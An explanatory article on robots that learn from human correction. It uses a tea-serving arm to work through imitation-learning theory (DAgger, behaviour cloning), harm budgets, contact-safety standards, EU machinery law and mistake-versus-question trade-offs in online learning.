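# Learning from human correction when mistakes can hurt people nearby

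## Why the mistakes that teach the learner can also hurt people

Learning from human correction is a way of training a machine while it works. A person, the *supervisor*, watches the machine, the *learner*, and signals when an action was wrong or is about to be, usually showing it a better one. Research papers also call the supervisor an "expert", "teacher" or "mentor". The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from examples of someone performing it instead of from rules written by a programmer. Corrections are useful because they respond to the learner's own errors and so address its weak points. If the learner works within reach of people, some of those errors can injure someone.

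### A robot arm that serves hot drinks

A robot arm in a frail person's home might pick up a mug of tea and hand it over a few times a day, with a carer supervising while it learns. Researchers already attempt similar tasks. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a wheelchair user drives a robot to a table, makes it grab a cup of water and tilts its wrist until the straw reaches the user's mouth. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes another robot working in a household, but calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike still mostly a pipe dream.

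Passing a full cup takes care even between two people. *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023) used an empty paper cup as the easy case and the same cup filled to the brim with water as the hazardous one, only because the water could spill. Hot liquid is much more hazardous. Water at 60 °C can cause deep burns in an adult after three seconds and burns through the full thickness of the skin after five, according to *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water*. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, calculated the burns caused by spilling tea or coffee on a clothed lap. The fabric cools the liquid a little but holds it against the skin. If the spill only just wets the cloth, blistering burns start at a liquid temperature of about 80–85 °C, and a larger spill does more damage at lower temperatures.

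A *state* is the situation at one moment, including the position of the arm and mug, how full the mug is, and where the person's hand is. The *policy* is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each state, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the mug is safely in the person's hand and 0 otherwise. Many papers use *costs* instead, where lower is better. A *demonstration* is a recording of the carer steering the arm through the whole handover. A *correction* is any signal from the carer that an action was or would be wrong, usually with a better action. The carer may press a button that means "too fast", or seize the arm and finish the movement, which is called a *takeover*.

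### How small errors grow

The simplest use of demonstrations is *behavior cloning*, which fits a policy to predict the action the carer took in each recorded state. A policy can do this very well and still fail, because success in operation depends, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), on whether the demonstrations cover the states that arise once the policy is in control. Suppose the arm grips the mug slightly too low and the mug tips by five degrees. The carer never let it tip, so no demonstration contains a tipping mug, and the policy's next action is little better than a guess. That action leads to a state even further from the recordings, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

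In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to copy a human's steering in a kart racing game, using the screen image as input. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. Extra laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a policy copied from a planning program often left the character stuck against an obstacle, because the program always jumped well before reaching one.

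Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in rounds. The learner first trains on demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the supervisor labels every state it reaches with the action that would have been right there. The learner trains again on the old and new data together, and the next round begins. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

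The theory behind DAgger puts numbers on the difference. Let a task last *T* steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the probability that the learner's action differs from the supervisor's. For a policy that copies demonstrations, the worst case is

extra cost ≤ *ε* × *T*²

because a mistake can come at any of the *T* steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. For a policy whose error rate is *ε* in the states it reaches itself, the bound is

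extra cost ≤ *u* × *ε* × *T*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor took over straight afterwards.

A handover of 100 seconds with ten decisions a second has *T* = 1,000. If the learner errs once in a thousand steps, *ε* = 0.001. The first bound is then 1,000 bad steps, which is every step in the task, so it guarantees nothing. If each step instead carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, and every step after the first mistake is also bad, then 63% of handovers contain a mistake and on average 368 of the 1,000 steps are bad. The second bound is 1 × *u*. If the carer could put any wrong action right within five bad steps, that is 5. But if the tea has already spilled into the person's lap, *u* may be close to 1,000 and the advantage of correction disappears.

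The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because *ε* is a different error rate in each bound. The first bound uses the error rate in states the carer visits, and the second uses the rate in states the learner visits, where 0.001 may be much harder to achieve.

### When copying is enough

For more than a decade many researchers took the *T*² growth as the main reason to prefer live correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way the older analysis measured error. They train the policy with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to the supervisor's actual action. They assume that some setting of the policy reproduces the supervisor exactly, and that one policy serves all steps of the task. For a supervisor who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove with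 confidence 1 − *δ* that

shortfall in reward ≤ 8*R* × ln(2*M*/*δ*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *M* the number of candidate policies and *R* the range of the total reward. *T* does not appear. With a reward of 1 for a safe handover and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1 however long the handover takes. For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations would keep the learner within one failed handover in a hundred of the carer's own record. (A neural network is not a list of a million policies, so the figure only illustrates the formula.)

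The proof compares whole handovers instead of single steps. If the learner and carer agree at every step, the result is identical; otherwise, the loss is at most *R*. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so a disagreement is equally likely on the carer's path and the learner's, and the penalty for leaving the demonstrated states disappears. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these assumptions no method, including live correction, can do better in every case. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, copying did not get worse as tasks got longer.

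So learning does not always require live mistakes. Whether the drinks arm can do without them depends on whether the assumptions hold, and several look doubtful in a living room. The carer sees the person's face and feels the weight of the mug, while the arm may have only one camera, so perhaps no policy available to it can reproduce what the carer does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested simulated robots that also had less information than their expert, on tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Copying got markedly worse as tasks got longer, and DAgger less so. The results suggest that the mismatch between learner and expert was more to blame than a shortage of data.

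Carers also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a supervisor who acts at random some fraction of the time, and a learner that should match the supervisor's behavior without the random actions. Once that fraction exceeds roughly 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of actions in the task (one action in a thousand for the handover), the number of demonstrations needed to learn by copying can grow exponentially with *T*. If the supervisor instead shows what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of *T*.

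A third difficulty is specific to machines that move. An arm's actions are continuous quantities such as speeds and angles, so they cannot match the carer's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with task length, even though the system damps out disturbances. This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking figure, which also has continuous actions, did not show this exponential growth.

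Some ways round this problem need no live corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that small random disturbances during the demonstrations can be enough, provided the supervisor's behaviour recovers from them, so that the recordings include recoveries. A carer could make such recordings using an arm that jitters slightly and a mug of cold water.

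The benefit of corrections varies a lot from task to task. In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on 800 successful recordings in each of two conditions. In one, all the recordings were plain demonstrations. In the other, 600 were recoveries, in which an expert program took over from a random point in one of the learner's failed attempts. Recoveries raised success from 0% to 54% at picking an object off a platform, and from 0% to 18% when the humanoid had to walk up to the platform first. The gains were smaller for opening a drawer (54% to 60%) and pressing a button (57% to 69%), which the humanoid often managed with plain demonstrations alone. Those demonstrations never produced a successful grasp, which is the first step of a handover. It is therefore reasonable for the arm to learn what it can from demonstrations first, including disturbed ones,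 and to keep live correction for the errors that remain.

### The useful states lie close to harm

Those remaining errors are awkward to collect because DAgger gets its data by leaving the learner in control. In the plain version, which Ross and colleagues found often works best, the supervisor steers only in the first round and afterwards just labels the correct actions. The mug goes wherever the learner sends it, even in the early rounds, when its policies are worst. Later variants choose when to hand control to the person.

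The informative moments are also spread unevenly over the task. *BEE* (2026), a study of real robots that learn from corrections, describes long manipulation tasks as depending on a few phases in which an error of millimetres undoes all earlier progress. For the arm, that phase is the last few centimetres, when the mug reaches the person's fingers. The sweep across an empty table endangers nobody, but the demonstrations already cover it. Foster and colleagues construct an extreme case, a task in which one state immediately reveals the right policy but the expert never visits it. Neither copying nor ordinary DAgger can use that state, while a learner that seeks it out needs only a few attempts. Similarly, a careful carer never lets a mug slip, so the demonstrations leave out the event the arm most needs to learn about.

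The risk is greater without a supervisor, because a robot that learns purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. A supervisor can correct the robot before it does damage, but the correction often comes late. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks and found that they tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad action. That delay is harmless when a robot fumbles a block, but a robot holding a mug can spill the drink before anyone steps in.

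Researchers who work with real participants face the same choice and sometimes give up the data. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a study of robot arms for caregiving, tested its method against a version without safety constraints, but left that version out of the meal-preparation trials because they involved sharp tools. This avoided the risk of the unconstrained arm cutting someone, but it also meant the study could not show how that arm would have behaved with a knife.

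### Who is at risk, and what can be undone

The arm can hurt three kinds of people. The *user* is the frail person, who gains most from a good handover but is also closest to the mug when a handover fails, and often can't pull back. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* lists the elderly and people with psychomotor disabilities among those most often injured by hot water. The *supervisor* is the carer, who knows that the arm is still learning and can step away, but whose job is to reach in when something goes wrong. A carer who catches a tipping mug may protect the user's lap but scald their own hand, so a correction can move harm from one person to another without removing it. A *bystander*, perhaps a visiting grandchild, gains nothing from the training, may not know about it, and never agreed to it. A safety record that counts only the user's injuries would leave out those to carers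 and bystanders.

Mistakes also differ in whether their damage can be undone. If the arm lets the mug wobble and then steadies it, or spills tea on the table, the mistake is *recoverable*. Someone can put things right, and the learner has a useful example. A *catastrophe* is a mistake whose damage cannot be undone, such as a deep burn. The quantity *u* in the DAgger bound captures part of this distinction, and some recent methods try to predict it. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) trains a learner to estimate whether it could get back to the expert's path, and in a simulated maze checks the estimate against what happens over the next 15 steps. Returning to the path is a fair test of recovery from a wobble, but it can miss a harmful spill, because the arm can be back on its path in 15 steps after spilling tea on someone's legs.

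The bounds also average mistakes that people would not average. With the cost of a step capped at 1, a burn that ruins an entire handover counts for at most 1,000, the same as one clumsy step in each of a thousand handovers. The bounds also describe only the policy that comes out of training, so they leave out any harm done during training. The number of DAgger rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to *u* × *T*, which for the arm means on the order of a thousand rounds even when every mistake is easy to fix. The kart learned far faster, in fifteen laps, and the game put it back in the middle of the track each time it fell.

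## Setting a limit on harm before training starts

Whoever runs live training has to limit the injuries it causes. A *harm budget* is the total expected harm that the people responsible will accept over the whole training period. They should write it down before the first live attempt, because after an accident they might be tempted to choose a limit that excuses it.

### Listing and grading the hazards

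European law already prescribes most of the steps. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer to set out how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it, identify the hazards, estimate each risk from its severity and probability, and eliminate or reduce the risks that are too high. For a machine that learns, the assessment must cover not only the policy installed on the first day but also hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

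The Regulation also lists what the European Commission weighs when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks. The criteria include how severe and how reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they can avoid it. These work equally well for a single arm that serves drinks. A first list might look like this:

| Event | Who it can hurt | Worst likely injury | Reversible? |
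|---|---|---|---|
| Tea spills on an empty table | Nobody | None | Yes |
| Gripper bumps a hand | User or carer | Bruise | Yes |
| Gripper traps fingers against a tray | User or carer | Fracture | Usually |
| Hot tea spills into a lap | User | Deep burn | No |
| Mug tips over a visiting child | Bystander | Deep burn | No |

### Estimating the harm

An arm in one home serves only a few drinks a day. Suppose instead that several arms in a care home share one policy and make 200 handovers a day, with carers watching. For each hazard,

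expected injuries = attempts × chance of a dangerous action × chance that it goes uncaught × chance that it then injures someone

If 2% of 200 daily handovers include a dangerous action, there are 4 dangerous actions a day. If the carers and any automatic safeguards intercept 95% of them, that leaves 0.2 *uncaught errors* a day, or 6 in 30 days. If one uncaught error in ten injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.6, and the chance of at least one injury in the month is about 45%. The figures are invented, but they show that intercepting 95% of dangerous actions gives little protection when attempts are frequent.

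Each intercepted action is also a correction from which the arms can learn, so the budget should show what a change costs in training data:

| Change | Corrections in 30 days | Uncaught errors | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 100 handovers a day instead of 200 | 57 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1% dangerous instead of 2% | 57 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 99% intercepted instead of 95% | 119 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
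| 90% intercepted instead of 95% | 108 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1% of uncaught errors injure instead of 10% | 114 | 6 | 0.06 |

Halving the number of handovers halves the injuries but also the corrections, so it may only spread the same harm over a longer period. Better interception reduces injuries without losing data. A device that stops the arm when the mug tilts, and catches four in five of the errors the carers miss, would raise the interception rate from 95% to 99%. But if a tired carer misses one dangerous action in ten instead of one in twenty, injuries double. The easiest measure is the one in the last row, serving lukewarm water during training, which removes most of the risk of burns while still letting the robot learn from every mistake.

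The calculation needs a separate line for each hazard, because multiplying overall averages can badly understate the harm. Suppose three of the four dangerous actions each day happen over the table, where the carers catch 99% and a spill hurts nobody. The fourth happens at the user's fingers, where the carers have less time to react and catch only 83%. Of the ones they miss, 40% cause an injury. The averages are still 95% caught and a one-in-ten chance of injury, but the expected number of injuries in 30 days is now 30 × 0.17 × 0.4, or about 2, more than three times the earlier figure.

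### Average risk and total risk

For bruises and small spills, an expected number is a reasonable target. For a catastrophe, the important quantity is the chance that it ever happens. If each step carries the same independent chance *p*, then after *N* steps

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

If the hazard is 1 in 100,000 per step, the chance of completing 100,000 steps without a catastrophe is about 37%. At 1,000 steps per handover, the care home would reach 100,000 steps after 100 handovers, around the middle of the first day. To keep the total chance of a catastrophe below 1% for 30 days, or 6 million steps, the hazard would have to be about 1 in 600 million per step. Demonstrating a rate that low takes an enormous amount of error-free operation.

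A learner should become safer with practice, but a rate that falls towards zero does not guarantee a small total. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe on the *n*th handover is 1/(*n* + 1), that is, one half, then one third, then one quarter. The chance of having had none after *N* handovers is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1)

which is 1% after 99 handovers and keeps falling. If the chance is 1/(*n* + 1)² instead, the product never drops below one half, however long the arms work. In both cases the average rate goes to zero. The difference is that the individual chances add up to a finite total only in the second case, so a plan for avoiding catastrophes has to limit that sum. (Both examples start with absurdly high risks, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

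### Writing the limit into the learning problem

Researchers often express a limit on harm as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version adds a cost for each action in each state, and a ceiling *d*:

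maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

One common way to train a system to maximize reward within a limit on harm is to subtract the measured harm, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The training program raises the weight when harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit.

This works well for harm that people are willing to average. But ten certain mild scalds at a cost of 1 each have the same expected cost as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disfiguring burn that costs 1,000. A limit on total risk rules out that exchange:

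chance of at least one catastrophe during the whole of training ≤ *δ*

Mathematically, the second limit can be a special case of the first. If the first catastrophe has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the sum runs over the whole of training, then the expected cost equals the chance of a catastrophe. In practice, the ceiling often applies to a single attempt and resets for the next. A ceiling of 0.001 catastrophes per handover then allows an average of 6 catastrophes in 6,000 handovers. Many methods also *discount* later costs, counting each step a little less than the one before. At 1% per step, a burn on the last of 1,000 steps counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a burn on the first, even though the mug reaches the user's fingers in the last steps. A learner that discovers costs by incurring them may also cause harm before it learns to stay under the ceiling.

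A workable budget therefore limits the expected number of recoverable injuries and, separately, the probability *δ* of a catastrophe. The choice of *δ* depends on what the people exposed to the risk would accept, so it cannot be derived mathematically. Bystanders who never agreed to take part have a claim to a lower *δ*.

Suppose the care home sets the limit at 1% over 30 days. One handover in 1,000 contains an uncaught error (2% × 5%), so 6,000 handovers contain 6 uncaught errors. To stay within the limit, no more than about one uncaught error in 600 may end in catastrophe. A rate that low is hard to believe if the drinks are freshly made tea, but plausible, at least for burns, if they are lukewarm water.

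### Contact and speed limits in the standards

Technical standards limit how hard a robot may hit or squeeze someone. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) now includes most of the requirements from an older specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot at a protective distance from the person, based on reaction time and stopping distance. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its effects. The new edition makes the requirements for power and force limiting mandatory (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Its pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body remain in an annex labelled informative, though the mandatory text refers to them.

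The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In *quasi-static* contact the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table. In *transient* contact it strikes a part that can recoil. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad contact with the arm or padding.

A robot can meet these limits by moving slowly, since halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such constraints, calculated speed limits for each body region and found that they are higher on average when clamping is ruled out. A robot that cannot track people reliably cannot determine which body part it might hit or whether that part could get trapped, so it must keep to fixed, cautious limits throughout.

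*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a transient contact with a bystander. In June 2026, a Unitree G1, a humanoid weighing about 70 pounds (32 kg), performed a spinning kick at a show in China's Xinjiang region and struck a boy who was watching. He doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured. Engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The boy was hit because he was standing within reach of a fast, heavy leg, and learning played no part.

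A handover can meet a contact limit and still be unsafe. The thresholds come partly from research, described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, in which the German accident insurers and the University of Mainz measured the pain caused by pressing a small angular plunger against the body. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that injury also depends on the person's tissue and the conditions of contact, so a guarantee is only as reliable as its model of both. A nudge far below any pain threshold can still tip a mug of tea. ISO's introduction contrasts a robot carrying a small hot metal bolt with one carrying a large box of paper tissues to show that similar applications can differ in risk.

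ISO 10218 does not cover the drinks arm. Part 2 covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and admit only working adults, and ISO's stated scope for Part 1 excludes healthcare robots, service robots open to the public and household products. The closest match is ISO 13482, which covers service robots outside industry and medicine. In June 2026, a final draft of its second edition, meant to replace the 2014 edition, was in the approval phase.

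The humanoid standard, ISO 25785-1, is further off. It will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in industrial workplaces. Cutting the power to these robots is a poor emergency measure because they may fall on someone. ISO still listed the standard as a committee draft in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028.

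China may make its own rules binding. 周 and 张 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua on 2 December, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. These are still plans to draft standards, so they don't bind anyone yet.

### What European law requires of a machine that learns

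ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European edition of ISO 10218-2, which ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) reproduces for Slovakia, describes itself as one voluntary means of meeting the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but a trial among care home residents would be hard to fit within that exemption.

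A European Union regulation sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not define "correct". A button that lets the carer take over would seem to fit, and a software repair might too, but the wording does not require the machine to learn from either.

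The machine and its operators also may not change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, and the text explicitly includes the learning phase. An outside body must assess any learned component that performs a safety function, but learning to move a mug does not by itself require this assessment. Builders therefore have a reason to keep the safety filter, which blocks dangerous actions, fixed while the policy learns. Designers must also take particular care to keep any object the machine holds from falling, which for this arm means the mug.

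Some AI-specific rules will take effect later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years. The duty to keep a learning machine correctable remains in force during the delay. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, confirms in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full.

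Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the drinks arm, this means using cooler drinks and spill-proof mugs before relying on an attentive carer. The Regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", but the budget's 95% interception rate depends on carers staying alert through 200 handovers a day, of which only about one in fifty involves a dangerous action.

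## How many mistakes and questions learning needs

The harm budget used a fixed rate of dangerous actions, 2% of handovers, but a learner that uses its corrections ought to stop repeating its errors. For some problems, theorists can prove a *mistake bound*, an upper limit on the number of errors the learner will ever make. They can also calculate how many of those errors it could avoid by asking the supervisor first.

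When the arm hands over the mug, it senses how hard the person is pulling. If it lets go while the pull is too weak, the mug falls. Suppose an unknown threshold separates "too weak" from "strong enough". Every candidate rule then has the form "let go if the pull is at least *t* newtons", and the learner has to find the right *t*.

### Counting the mistakes

The mistake-bound model goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The learner starts with a list *H* of candidate rules, one of which is correct. In each round, an imaginary adversary who knows how the learner works picks the most difficult case for it, here a strength of pull. The learner predicts "let go" or "hold" and then finds out the right answer. A limit on mistakes that holds against this adversary also holds for any real sequence of handovers, including those in which the learner's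 own errors lead it into unfamiliar states, where policies copied from demonstrations tend to fail.

The *halving method* keeps every rule that fits all the answers so far and predicts whatever most of those rules predict. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and the learner drops them. Therefore

mistakes ≤ log₂|*H*|

where |*H*| is the number of rules. For a million rules the logarithm is 19.9, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

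Some lists are easier than their length suggests. Suppose each of a million rules gives "yes" for one case only, a different case for each rule. A learner that always predicts "no" makes a single mistake, because the first "yes" identifies the rule. The *Littlestone dimension* measures this difficulty exactly, by means of a *mistake tree* that sets out the adversary's plan. With four possible thresholds (1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons), the tree has four paths:

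| First pull | Right answer | Second pull | Right answer | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | Let go | 1 N | Let go | 1 N |
| 2 N | Let go | 1 N | Hold | 2 N |
| 2 N | Hold | 3 N | Let go | 3 N |
| 2 N | Hold | 3 N | Hold | 4 N |

The adversary can force two mistakes by declaring each of the learner's first two predictions wrong, because some threshold will still fit those answers. It cannot force a third, because a tree with three levels has eight paths, each needing a different rule, and there are fewer than eight rules. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, which is two in this case.

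Littlestone proved that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the set of possible rules, and that one method never makes more. For each possible answer, the method calculates the dimension of the rules that would remain if that answer were correct, then predicts the answer with the larger dimension. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

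For a million thresholds the dimension is 19, so halving is already as good as possible. If the threshold can lie anywhere on a continuous range, the dimension is infinite, as Montasser (2026) points out in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*. The adversary can always find another pull between the strongest known failure and the weakest known success. A real force sensor has limited resolution, so the dimension stays finite, and doubling the resolution adds only one possible mistake.

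### Asking instead of guessing

Nineteen dropped mugs may still be too many. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined a stricter model, KWIK, in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner may answer "I don't know" (an *abstention*) and then see the right answer, but any prediction it makes must be correct. The simplest KWIK learner predicts only if all the remaining rules agree and asks otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so it needs at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

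Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless one particular peacemaker is there too, and the owner wants to predict which groups will fight. Twenty regulars can form about a million groups, but there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 379 questions are enough. Some infinite lists of possibilities need even fewer questions. For example, a learner can calculate the distance from anywhere on a tabletop to an unknown spot once it knows the true distance from three places that do not lie on one line.

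Random outcomes make questions much less informative. If a user grips the mug properly on some unknown fraction of attempts, Li and colleagues' formula gives 738 as the number of questions needed to estimate that fraction to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

For the million thresholds the KWIK limit is 999,999 questions, and an adversary can force all of them by starting with the weakest pull and raising it one step at a time. At 200 handovers a day, that would take almost 14 years. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, found that permitting even one mistake changes the figure enormously. Their learner compares the number of remaining rules on each side. If at least 1,000 of them are in the minority, it asks, and the answer eliminates at least 1,000 rules, which can happen no more than 1,000 times. If the minority is smaller,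 it follows the majority. Should that turn out to be wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules are left, and the learner can finish with fewer than 1,000 further questions and no more mistakes. The total is at most 2,000. With *k* mistakes allowed, the same idea gives

questions ≤ (*k* + 1) × |*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1))

The problem resembles an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you have to try every floor from the bottom up, but with two you can skip floors and, if the first egg breaks, use the second to check the ones you skipped.

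Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, worked out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and questions for any list of rules. They add a third branch to each point of the mistake tree for when the learner asks. Their dimension for a budget of *k* mistakes is the largest total of mistakes and questions that an adversary can force on a learner that never exceeds the budget. The optimal learner calculates how many mistakes and questions the adversary could still force after each of its three options ("let go", "hold" and "ask"), and takes the option with the lowest total. Once it has used up its budget, it asks whenever the remaining rules disagree.

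With four thresholds and no mistakes allowed, the learner needs three questions. With one mistake allowed, it can ask about the 2-newton pull and then guess between the two remaining thresholds, so the total of questions and mistakes is two. The total was also two without questions, but both were mistakes, so asking the question replaces one mistake without increasing the total.

For a million rules the figures are:

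| Mistakes allowed | Questions that suffice (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes and questions together, at worst (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

The last column shows the most that any list of a million rules can need, and thresholds need exactly that much. Reducing the permitted mistakes from 19 to nine adds one event to the total, while reducing them from one to none adds almost a million. A trainer should therefore readily make the first reduction, but make the second only where a mistake would be very serious.

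Both general methods have to track every remaining rule, which is impractical for long lists. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast method for one common type of problem, and it is safer because every mistake it makes is a false alarm. Suppose a carer lists 20 possible warning signs, such as a trembling hand or a wet handle, and a handover is dangerous if it shows any sign from an unknown subset of them. The learner sorts the signs into dangerous, harmless and undecided. It stops if a handover shows a sign known to be dangerous, and goes ahead if all the signs shown are known to be harmless. If no sign shown is known to be dangerous but one is undecided, it asks, which settles that sign. If two or more are undecided, it assumes danger. When that assumption is wrong, all the undecided signs present are harmless, so one mistake settles at least two of them. The learner therefore makes at most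 ten mistakes, and its mistakes and questions together never exceed 20. These guarantees depend on the carer's list being complete and on someone telling the learner when an alarm was false.

Researchers have applied these ideas to learning from a teacher. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison took a method built on mistake-bound learners and replaced those learners with ones that combine the mistake-bound and KWIK models.

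### When no rule fits every case

All these counts assume that one rule on the list is always right. But a person whose hand cramps may pull hard on the mug and still be unable to hold it, so no threshold on the pull is always right. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the best rule to be wrong on up to *l* cases. They show that in some problems, even with only one rule on the list, no finite number of questions can then guarantee fewer than *l* mistakes. If there is a single exception among infinitely many cases, a learner that must never be wrong has to ask about every new case, because the adversary can place the exception wherever the learner first acts without asking.

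If the budget *k* is at least *l*, learning is possible again, with

mistakes + questions ≤ *e* × (*k* + 1) × |*H*|^(1/(*k* + 1 − *l*))

where *e* is about 2.718. For a million rules and two exceptions, a budget of two mistakes gives a useless limit of about 8 million. Three mistakes bring it down to 10,873, and four to 1,359. In a trial of 6,000 handovers the arm could of course ask every time, but then the carer would be making all the decisions.

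A learner that expects exceptions shouldn't discard a rule after one failure, since even the best rule may fail. The method in Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992) predicts by a weighted vote among rules, and it reduces the weight of a rule that errs but doesn't remove it.

An adversary who picks every case is also a harsh model of a care home, where most handovers are similar. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixture in which ordinary cases are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of awkward ones without the learner knowing which they are. One rule still gives the right answer in every case. The relevant measure of difficulty is now the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can label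 in every possible combination. For thresholds it is only 1, even on a continuous range, because no threshold can give "let go" for a weak pull and "hold" for a stronger one.

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, Blanchard and colleagues' formula for thresholds limits it to 30 mistakes in 6,000 handovers, with an average of at most two needless questions, meaning questions about ordinary cases. A more cautious setting gives 14 mistakes and up to 200 needless questions. The model does not penalize questions about inserted cases, although they take just as much of a carer's time.

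Without that knowledge, the limits are much weaker. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows that, for any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces some problem on which it makes on the order of *T*^α mistakes or *T*^(1−α) needless abstentions over *T* rounds. Balancing the two gives √*T*, or about 77 of each in 6,000 handovers, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues found a method that matches this limit when the adversary has to choose the inserted cases in advance. Montasser drops the assumption that some rule fits every case and counts only the mistakes beyond those the best rule makes. For rules that draw a straight boundary between "yes" and "no", a learner can keep both these excess mistakes and needless abstentions to roughly *T*^(2/3), or about 330.

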